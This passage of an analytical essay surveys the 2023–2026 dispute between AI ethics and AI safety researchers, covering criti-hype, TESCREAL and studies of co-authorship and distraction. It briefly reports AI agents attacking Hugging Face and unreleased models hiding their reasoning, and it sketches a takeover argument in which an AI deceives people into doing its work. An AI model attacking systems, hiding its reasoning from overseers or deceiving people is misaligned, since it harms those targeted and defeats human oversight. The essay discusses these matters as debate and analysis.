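Three days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They accused the signatories of ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. This was partly unfair, since the letter did warn of propaganda and of decisions by "unelected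 tech leaders". Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists and the workers who develop trauma from filtering a model's outputs.

Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google that May worsened the dispute. He told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had organised Google staff against a military drone contract in 2017. She says the company forced her out, while Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews a "redemption tour" and said he had never shown up when women at Google took risks to oppose the company.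 She took him to mean that the present harms were not existential to *him*.

Some ethicists tried to reconcile the two sides. Wendell Wallach, a veteran of the field, was himself sceptical of the more futuristic fears. In Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), he described how researchers had piled onto Senator Chris Murphy for a worried tweet about ChatGPT. Murphy concluded that they wanted people like him to stay out of the conversation, which Wallach thought would benefit only the companies.

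### Are the warnings speculative?

The most careful case against existential risk from AI came from machine-learning researchers, one of them a vice president at Google. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues granted that superintelligence was possible and considered how one species wipes out another, which is by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They argued that AI doesn't compete with anyone, because people supply its chips, electricity and repairs. A superintelligence would therefore have as much reason to preserve people as people have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. In their view, it could do without people only after somebody had automated everything from mines to chip factories, which would take a long time, and each step would be a visible "checkpoint" where people could intervene.

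This is a good argument because it specifies what would count as a warning. But the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that an AI without robots could pay people to do its work or deceive them into doing it. Depending on people would also give it a reason to spare them only for as long as it needed them. And a warning is useful only if companies stop when they see it, but a company racing its rivals to automate a factory has a strong reason to keep going.

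Richards and colleagues also compare the x-risk argument to Pascal's wager, as Phil Goetz did in 2008. The comparison works against someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion. But a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so the disagreement is about whether 1% is a reasonable estimate.

The ethicists have a point here, because nobody has a way to measure the probability. The leading members of the x-risk community who answered the Summit survey gave figures from 5% to 95%. But "negligible" is also an estimate and requires just as much evidence, which calling the idea science fiction doesn't provide. Häggström notes that someone in 1920 would have called a 1969 moon landing science fiction too.

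### Do they flatter the products?

In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's sales pitch. A chief executive who warns that a product might end the world is also telling investors that it is very powerful. Ethicists thought this explained why the heads of AI companies were willing to sign statements about extinction.

AI companies can benefit from the warnings, but that is little evidence of whether the warnings are true. A drug company might boast about how strong its painkiller is, and the painkiller might still be strong enough to kill. The theory that the warnings are advertising also fits some people much better than others. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut the industry down, which would not help companies sell chatbots. The investor Marc Andreessen stood to make a fortune from AI, so he had a reason to repeat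 the warnings if they were good advertising. Instead, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reported that he called the fear of extinction unscientific and wanted everyone to build as fast as possible.

### Do they shift the blame?

Gebru and colleagues wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They feared that talk of "powerful digital minds" would let a company treat its own decisions as the behaviour of a machine. They also objected to the idea that AI was coming whatever anyone did and society could only adapt, arguing that companies had chosen to race for profit.

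This criticism fits the argument Anthropic and OpenAI have used to justify themselves, that somebody was going to build AGI anyway, but it fits PauseAI badly, because PauseAI's members stand outside the companies' offices and blame them by name. In general, saying that a machine might act against its maker's wishes doesn't excuse the maker. A dangerous dog also has a will of its own, and that is why its owner is responsible for it.

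The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why both descriptions are necessary. A headline that says "AI agents hacked a company" leaves out OpenAI, which built the agents and ran them. But if investigators stop at OpenAI's responsibility, they won't find out why the agents did it or how to prevent the next attack. (Hugging Face was Mitchell's employer when she signed the 2023 reply.)

### Are the wrong people doing the warning?

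Whittaker observed that the people who raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI were mostly women, particularly women of colour, and that the press listened only when "the father" spoke. Other ethicists add that the x-risk community is too uniform to speak for humanity. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the two camps' complaints about each other, including the complaint that rich white men fear extinction because it is the only AI disaster that would reach them.

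This account is largely right about who gets attention. Gebru lost her job at Google over a paper on language models two and a half years before Hinton made world news by leaving the company voluntarily. Respondents to the EA Survey are also mostly white and mostly male, unlike the world's population.

But we can't tell whether a superintelligence would be controllable from who is warning about it. Who is warning matters more when choosing which problems to work on. People who have never been turned down for a loan by an algorithm may honestly not see why that problem is urgent. The charge of ignoring earlier warnings also applies mainly to Hinton and the companies. Yudkowsky had no power at Google, and for years almost nobody listened to him either.

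### What the safety side says about the ethicists

Häggström, who says his heart is with AI safety, writes that the safety researchers he talked to minded hearing that their own work was harmful and should stop, but almost never minded the ethicists' actual work. He had expected to find that each camp wanted the other to be quiet.

He also complains that ethicists rarely explain what is wrong with the argument for AI risk, and instead joke about the *Terminator* films. Bristow and colleagues list other terms that ethicists have used, including "fetish" for the fear of extinction and "spicy autocorrect" for the models. Safety researchers add that if superintelligence is coming, reducing bias in today's models is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. That is a poor comparison, because people are already being refused jobs as a result of that bias.

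Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he thought machines replacing people was a greater danger than biased systems, but he added that the bias was already doing harm and that dealing with it was urgent. Gebru and Émile Torres later quoted him without the qualification, which made him sound as if he didn't care about bias. Häggström calls the cut malicious, and it was misleading whatever the motive.

Häggström is less convincing when he speculates about his opponents' psychology. He suggests that people who see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to understand a threat that kills everyone equally. Whittaker speculated in a similar way when she attributed Hinton's fears to his money and power. Häggström's theory also leaves out sceptics such as Richards, who gave detailed reasons.

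### Two kinds of sceptic

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who left Google for DAIR, extended the parrot argument to the whole industry. They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a jumble of unrelated technologies and call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". In their view, people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction are selling the same story, that AI is all-powerful and inevitable. They want readers to ask what a product automates, how it was tested, and who gains or loses by it, and they also recommend ridicule.

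Those are good questions for a hospital about to buy a diagnostic tool. But Bender and Hanna assume from the start that the systems lack understanding, so it is hard to see what an AI could do to change their minds.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think AI is a con, though Narayanan helped start the research on bias with a 2017 study showing that programs pick up human prejudices from text. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and spread about as slowly. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Likewise, a model that can pass a medical exam doesn't change medicine until hospitals, insurers and regulators learn how to use it.

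Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An intelligent system can do only what people give it the means to do, and they expect organisations to hand over control gradually, after it has proved reliable at less important tasks. Engineers already have audits, access limits and fail-safes for dangerous machinery. So Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than confine AI to a few licensed companies, which would concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

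This position can hold even if AI advances a great deal, because it depends on how fast institutions move. It is weakest when AI companies use their own systems internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had not released, so slow-moving hospitals and regulators could not delay their use. AI companies are also the organisations most likely to give their newest systems real work before anyone else has tested them.

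### What the Riemann proof does to these arguments

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

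Aaronson (2026) used "stochastic parrots" as a joke in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but some readers took it seriously and scolded him for insulting the models.

The parrot theory failed as a guide to what language models would be able to do. In 2021 Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in these models, and doubted that building bigger ones was a good use of researchers' time. Most readers would not have expected a later model to solve the most famous problem in mathematics five years later.

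Bender has two possible defences. First, the paper was about systems that learn only to predict text, and companies have since trained their models in other ways too, such as by rewarding correct answers. Second, a Lean proof is pure form. A computer can check it without understanding what a prime number is, so mathematics may be where a machine without meaning does best. The theory of meaning could therefore still be true, but it would no longer offer any reassurance. If a system can settle a 167-year-old question by manipulating form, it may also be able to break into a computer that way. The x-risk argument never required a machine to understand anything in Bender's sense, or to be conscious, which Whittaker denied in 2023.

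Other people have responded by raising the standard. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Alpöge admitted that most of his text was probably unnecessary, and within days there was a 76,000-line version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed. It is reasonable to want insight from mathematics, but whether people learn anything from a proof is a separate question from how capable the system that found it is.

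The proof is not evidence about AI systems' goals. Whittaker told an audience in June 2023 that there was "no evidence A.I. is on the brink of malevolent superintelligence", and a theorem about primes has no bearing on malevolence. The Hugging Face attack and the reports of unreleased models that hid their reasoning are more relevant to that question. The proof also doesn't refute the argument of Richards and colleagues, because a machine that can do mathematics still needs people to build its power stations.

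Companies can still exaggerate, but critics who raise the hype objection can no longer assume that a startling claim is false just because it would help sell the product.

Much of the ethicists' case holds even if AI is highly capable. *Gender Shades* showed that a system can perform very well on average and still fail one group badly, and this can be true of a system that outperforms any mathematician. A more capable hiring program may do more damage, since more employers will trust it. A model's ability also doesn't show that its makers had a right to the text they trained it on, or that they paid fair wages to the people who labelled it.

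As AI systems improve, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for their results. On the day the proof was announced, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human being could claim to be responsible for it or even to understand it. The association also doubted that any mathematician could be certain the proof was correct, a doubt the checks soon answered. Its main complaint was about the power of AI companies, which it said now control instruments of scientific research that could threaten lives, and "urgently require democratic oversight". The association still called the milestone publicity, as a critic of hype would have in 2023, but it took the machine's ability for granted and feared it.

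In 2023, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors listed the concentration of power among neglected harms. By 2026, most attendees at the x-risk community's Summit also wanted more work on people using AI to seize power.

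## Does one ideology hold it together?

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the people who warn about AGI and the people who race to build it belong to one movement with roots in eugenics. They call it the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of seven ideologies. They invented the acronym while writing "The TESCREAL bundle" (*First Monday*, April 2024), a paper on eugenic ideas in AGI research, because they kept having to explain which movements each person belonged to.

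### The seven parts

- **Transhumanism** is the hope of overcoming biological limits through technology. Bostrom (2005), a supporter, includes much longer healthy lives and the eradication of disease among the possibilities.
- **Extropianism**, the creed of Max More's Extropy Institute, was the first organised form of transhumanism. More meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy: growing intelligence, order and vitality.
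- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that AI will soon improve itself until it far surpasses people, and that people should help this to go well.
- **Cosmism**, in the modern version that Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, looks forward to digital minds that spread through space and re-engineer the universe. An older Cosmism began in nineteenth-century Russia.
- **Rationalism** is the LessWrong community's project of reasoning more accurately.
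- **Effective altruism** tries to find where money and careers do the most good.
- **Longtermism** gives priority to the long-run future. In a strong version from 2019, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that one may "simply ignore" an action's effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

Gebru and Torres argue, roughly, that these movements share people, money and a vision of the future in which posthumans colonise space. In their view, that vision descends from twentieth-century eugenics and still carries its prejudices. Because AGI companies and the people who fear AGI both want this future, they conclude, both are part of the same project.

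### People and money

These movements did share people, especially in the early years. Bostrom alone links the Extropians' mailing list to effective altruism and longtermism, and Yudkowsky fits nearly as many of the labels. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, adds that Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a 2007 book that Goertzel co-edited. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, mostly from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

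Some of the financial links are much weaker. Open Philanthropy gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, also advises Elon Musk's xAI. Globaia's list of funding wrongly records the grant as money for xAI. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *Against TESCREALISM* that a donor's faults don't carry over to the recipient, so a gift from Peter Thiel would not make the Red Cross bad. A shared donor matters if the money changed what the recipients did, but showing that takes more evidence than a list of grants.

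### The posthuman future

The early writings do describe a common dream. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote in 1995 of "a cosmic rescue mission to promote paradise engineering throughout the universe". Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. At Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live discussion in July 2023, Torres set that number against the 1.3 billion people who live in poverty today. Dividing one by the other gives

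1.3 × 10^9 ÷ 10^58 = 1.3 × 10^−49,

so reducing the risk of extinction by about one part in 10^49 would count for as much as saving the lives of all 1.3 billion. Torres fears that people who think this way will come to treat any present suffering as trivial. Bostrom has described even the worst disasters of the twentieth century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that philosophers generally treat such sums as paradoxes to be resolved. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI think the danger is close and fairly likely, so their case doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous future. The Summit survey confirms that the community's leaders see the danger this way. But Bostrom did use a smaller version of the sum to argue for work on existential risk, so Torres didn't make up the reasoning.

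Not everyone in these movements wants to create digital minds and colonise space. Adelstein gives the example of Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering and opposes both.

### The eugenics charge

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others from doing so. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany copied its programme. Torres calls this the first wave of eugenics. The second wave, which began with the genetic engineering of the 1970s, relies on technology and on parents' choices. Its defenders call it "liberal eugenics", though Torres thinks it would restrict freedom in practice.

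The biologist Julian Huxley is a link between eugenics and transhumanism. In 1957 he used the word "transhumanism" for the idea that the human species could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society.

Huxley's career shows where transhumanism came from, but it doesn't show that transhumanism is wrong, let alone that effective altruism is. Adelstein calls the argument a genetic fallacy. If his great-great-grandfather had been a eugenicist, he writes, the same logic would make him one too. He traces effective altruism to MacAskill, Toby Ord and the philosopher Peter Singer, and says none of them is a eugenicist. Torres would dispute this in Singer's case, because Singer co-wrote a 1980s book that defended infanticide for some disabled newborns.

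Gebru and Torres also make a claim about the present, which the charge of genetic fallacy doesn't address. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, says that racism, ableism and other eugenic attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Their evidence includes messages on the Extropians list that ranked races by intelligence, and leading longtermists' approving citations of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal scheme for scoring people that took points away from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120.

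Their most damaging evidence is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student in London. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) describes finding it the year before. Bostrom wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, according to *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* in Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper. He added that most people would hear the sentence as hatred, and used a racial slur to make the point.

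Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive. *Apology for an Old Email* explains that the discussion had been about offensive styles of communication. In it, he "completely" repudiated what he had written, called the slur repulsive, and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending the email. He also said the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the email that he thought the sentence was true. On whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, he said it was not his field and left the question to others.

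Some effective altruists found Bostrom's apology inadequate. *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a post on the EA Forum, said it read like damage control from someone who might still hold the email's views to some degree. Oxford investigated and, according to an extract Bostrom added to his apology, concluded in August 2023 that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that the apology was sincere.

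*Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (Gault and Pearson, 2023) points out that Bostrom had also listed "dysgenic pressures" among existential threats, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than intelligent ones and gradually change the species. He did include this in his 2002 paper on existential risks, but concluded that evolution was too slow for it to matter before other changes overtook it.

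In his apology Bostrom says he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favours wide parental choice over genetic screening, including some enhancements. That is close to what Torres calls the second wave. Their disagreement is therefore partly about whether a couple choosing an embryo is the same kind of act as a state sterilising people. The common meaning of eugenics seems to be mainly about coercion, which Bostrom's position does not involve.

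The evidence shows that racist ideas circulated among some of the people who shaped the early community, and that at least some effective altruists later ranked people by IQ. Finding out how common such attitudes are now would take a survey or a study of how these organisations hire. The evidence has no bearing on whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

### Builders and opponents

Gebru told the Truthdig audience that the promise of utopia and the fear of apocalypse were "two sides of the same coin". In her account, the same people panic whenever someone else is about to build AGI, and then start a company to build it themselves. Musk, who helped start OpenAI and later started xAI, fits this description well.

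Torres divides the movement into accelerationists and "doomers", and says both camps imagine the same utopia but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen seemed to enjoy the association, and for a while he described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

Brennan accepts part of this. A medieval peasant who visited modern America would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and free speech, and would need a name for what they share. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will change the world very quickly, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their disagreement baffling.

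Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Two people can want the same future and still disagree about whether to proceed if one of them thinks proceeding would be catastrophic. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

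Gebru and Torres's practical conclusion doesn't depend on this history. They say engineers can test a system that detects a crop disease, because they know what it is for, but can't properly test one that is meant to do anything at all. They would therefore build only tools with well-defined jobs. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also says that AGI has no agreed definition. Developers can test a general model on thousands of separate tasks, but they can't anticipate every use. MIRI would presumably welcome the conclusion that nobody should build one yet.

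### Hinton and Bengio

Gebru conceded in the same discussion that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had not been part of the bundle. She had known Bengio for years, and his brother had been her manager. She said Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". For Hinton, she pointed to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She compared the attraction to that of a secular religion and wondered whether scientists wanted to feel important.

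Conversations like these may well explain how Hinton and Bengio came across the argument, but not whether they were right to accept it. Hinton had a technical reason of his own. The theory also risks being circular, because if every outsider who comes to fear AI is assumed to have picked up the ideology from an insider, no convert could ever count as evidence against the theory.

### Torres against effective altruism

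According to Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres published a critique of transhumanism early on. But Torres later spent years as a longtermist, and gave the Truthdig audience three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical case for longtermism weaker than expected, and studying utopian movements that turned violent. Many of those movements combined a vision of paradise with the belief that good ends justify the means. Torres asks what would be ruled out if the end were paradise for 10^58 people.

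Brennan answers that moral philosophers have always discussed repugnant thought experiments, and that effective altruists rarely follow theirs to their conclusions. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", the point at which they distrust an argument because its conclusion is monstrous. Brennan admits that nobody can say on principle where to stop. This makes Torres's worry reasonable, though there is little evidence that anyone has acted on the worst conclusions. Hendrycks, who himself works to prevent extinction, has a similar fear about utilitarians at AI companies.

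By September 2026 Torres was calling effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and warning that Anthropic's share offering would bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres accuses its leaders of hypocrisy as well as bad philosophy. MacAskill told television viewers that he gave away half his income, but did not mention that he had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his book. The charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism bought an Oxfordshire mansion for about $18.5 million, and most members learned of it from Torres's tweet. Torres also says that MacAskill and others spread the myth that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, although he had a $35 million penthouse.

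These are serious complaints about how the movement's leaders used money and presented themselves, and they give donors a reason to ask for better accounts. But a leader's hypocrisy doesn't make a malaria net less effective or invalidate a sound argument about AI.

### What the label is good for

Several scholars have taken up the idea. Ethan Zuckerman used it in *Prospect* magazine to explain why arguments between accelerationists and their opponents crowd out questions about whom AI systems exclude. Anita Say Chan, whose book *Predatory Data* traces today's data industry to eugenics, joined Gebru and Torres for a discussion at Data & Society, a research institute. Hanna also recommends the paper in *The Myth of AGI*, but she is director of research at Gebru's institute, so her support is hardly independent.

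Critics on the left include James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University. They call TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that leaves out the progressive wing of each philosophy. They were still contesting the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The label "conspiracy theory" is unfair, since Gebru and Torres rely mostly on public writings and friendships that nobody hid. But the complaint about missing progressives is partly fair, because anyone who selects each movement's worst members will find that they resemble one another.

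Torres has since narrowed the claim, writing that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals are not "TESCREALists". This is more accurate, but it means finding out what a person believes before applying the label. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, still describes a movement that concludes humanity must build AGI "as quickly as possible" while keeping it under its builders' control. That is a recognisable, if hostile, description of an AI company, but it is wrong about MIRI, which wants governments to stop AGI development.

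The concept is most useful for understanding the years before about 2015. It explains why a few transhumanists were among the founders of the x-risk institutes and the first investors in DeepMind, and why early papers on extinction discuss posthumans so much. It is much less useful for understanding the people who have joined since 2023. A PauseAI volunteer can object to strangers risking her children's lives without holding any of the seven ideologies, and probably few of the 100,000 people who signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence have heard of Cosmism.

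## How separate are the two fields, and does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with people from their own field, though about half of those who publish regularly have worked on both subjects. Experiments have found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people worry less about bias or lost jobs. It is much less clear whether the warnings take money or legislators' time away from those problems, as many critics feared.

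### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the split in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". The search returned many irrelevant papers, so they used Google's Gemini to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

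Papers with only safety terms were counted as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network linking co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. *Homophily*, the share of these links that stay within one group, was 73.5% for safety researchers, 68.2% for ethics researchers and 83.1% overall.

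It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. This happens because a link between the fields counts against each field separately, but only once in the total. For every link between the fields, safety has 0.735 ÷ 0.265 ≈ 2.77 internal links and ethics has 0.682 ÷ 0.318 ≈ 2.14, so the overall share is

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%.

The two groups have similar numbers of links, so if people chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half the links would be internal. Roytburg and Miller also compared the real network with *null models*, which are scrambled versions of it. They made some by shuffling the safety and ethics labels while keeping every link, and others by reconnecting the links at random while keeping each person's number of links. The scrambled networks almost never had as much homophily as the real one, so chance is unlikely to explain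 the separation.

### The people in the middle

The paper describes the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This overstates the separation, because the paper labels 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers as mixed. The sum above works only if there are two groups, so the calculation must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned them to the nearer field. It probably assigned them, because without them there could be no links between the fields. Any paper shared by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have made at least one of them mixed. Many of the links "within" a field may therefore join two people who both publish on both subjects.

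The finding about bridges between the fields is weaker still. A long enough chain of co-authors connects most safety researchers to most ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that just 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In their results, however, they rank authors rather than papers, and find that the best-connected 5% of authors carry 88.1% of the shortest chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. This suggests that a few prolific people connect the whole network, and that the split between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points.

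The distances between researchers also suggest a less dramatic split than the abstract does. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% in a network with shuffled labels, which is a real gap. But the figure for ethics–ethics pairs is only 15.0%, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered among many small groups, whereas safety researchers are more closely connected, with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs within five steps.

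It is also unclear how many of these safety researchers belong to the x-risk community. The safety keywords include "AI robustness", "out-of-distribution" and "explainability", so an engineer who stops an image classifier from failing on blurry photographs can count as a safety researcher without having any opinion about extinction. The study also leaves out preprints, forum posts and company reports, where the x-risk community publishes much of its work. Its numbers may therefore considerably understate how far MIRI is from the ethics conferences.

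*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses a sample closer to the x-risk community itself. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of which they collected from particular researchers and organisations, including MIRI, Redwood, METR, Anthropic and DeepMind. They left out blog posts, and one person sorted all the papers by subject from their titles and abstracts.

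Most of the differences they found are unsurprising. Ethics papers discuss injustice, facial recognition and the right to challenge a decision, while safety papers discuss catastrophes, technical bugs and hidden "backdoors" in models. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers inspect the reasoning that models write out before answering, a method ethics researchers had not taken up.

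But abstracts in the two fields have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of this may be only because scientists now write with the same chatbots.

### Do headlines about extinction distract readers?

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) quoted the researcher Kate Crawford making it. Ethicists such as Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini made it in 2023, but so did Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who had commercial reasons to play down the danger. Socialists also make this charge.

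Talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms or toward them, and you have to look at the evidence to find out which effect is stronger. In Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander points out that hardly anyone tells sports fans to worry about climate change instead. He suggests that two topics can be substitutes or complements, and that closely related topics are more likely to be one or the other. For example, two AI bills are substitutes if they need the same slot on a committee's calendar, while two AI stories are complements if the first scares a reader into clicking on the second.

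In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments on 10,800 readers, run in the first half of 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants saw five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

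Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
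| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (unclear) |
| How serious present harms would be | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| How likely present harms are | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means the change could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some impressive results by luck, so they set a stricter standard for each one.

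The headlines made people more afraid of an existential catastrophe. In the first study they also made people slightly more worried about present harms. The critics' strongest support comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less (−0.42). The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that alone is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

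A better reason for doubt is that the third and largest study did not repeat the fall found in the second. Its margin of error, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall that large. The studies differed in method, though, since people in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind and people in the third rated them all. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result, while the text more carefully reports no consistent evidence of distraction.

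Participants in every group of the third study thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found a similar pattern. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. If most people are fairly unmoved by the risk of extinction, it is unlikely to be crowding out their other worries.

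But participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could give both extinction and present harms the highest rating. The experiments didn't study editors, donors or ministers, who have to divide limited space, money and time between the two. They also measured the effect of only five headlines, immediately after people read them, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

### Searches, grants and laws

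Public attention to the ethicists did not fall when warnings of extinction became widespread in the spring of 2023. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose over the following months, and Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster than before.

This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT was making people curious about everything to do with AI. After adjusting for general interest in AI, the results are more mixed. More searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for Bender and for Buolamwini's campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, but with slightly fewer for "AI ethics" and fewer for "copyright", though most people who look up copyright are not thinking about AI. For most topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

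In October 2023, Buolamwini argued that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones shifts resources and legislative attention. But her group's funding had just gone up. The Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford also raised its support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years.

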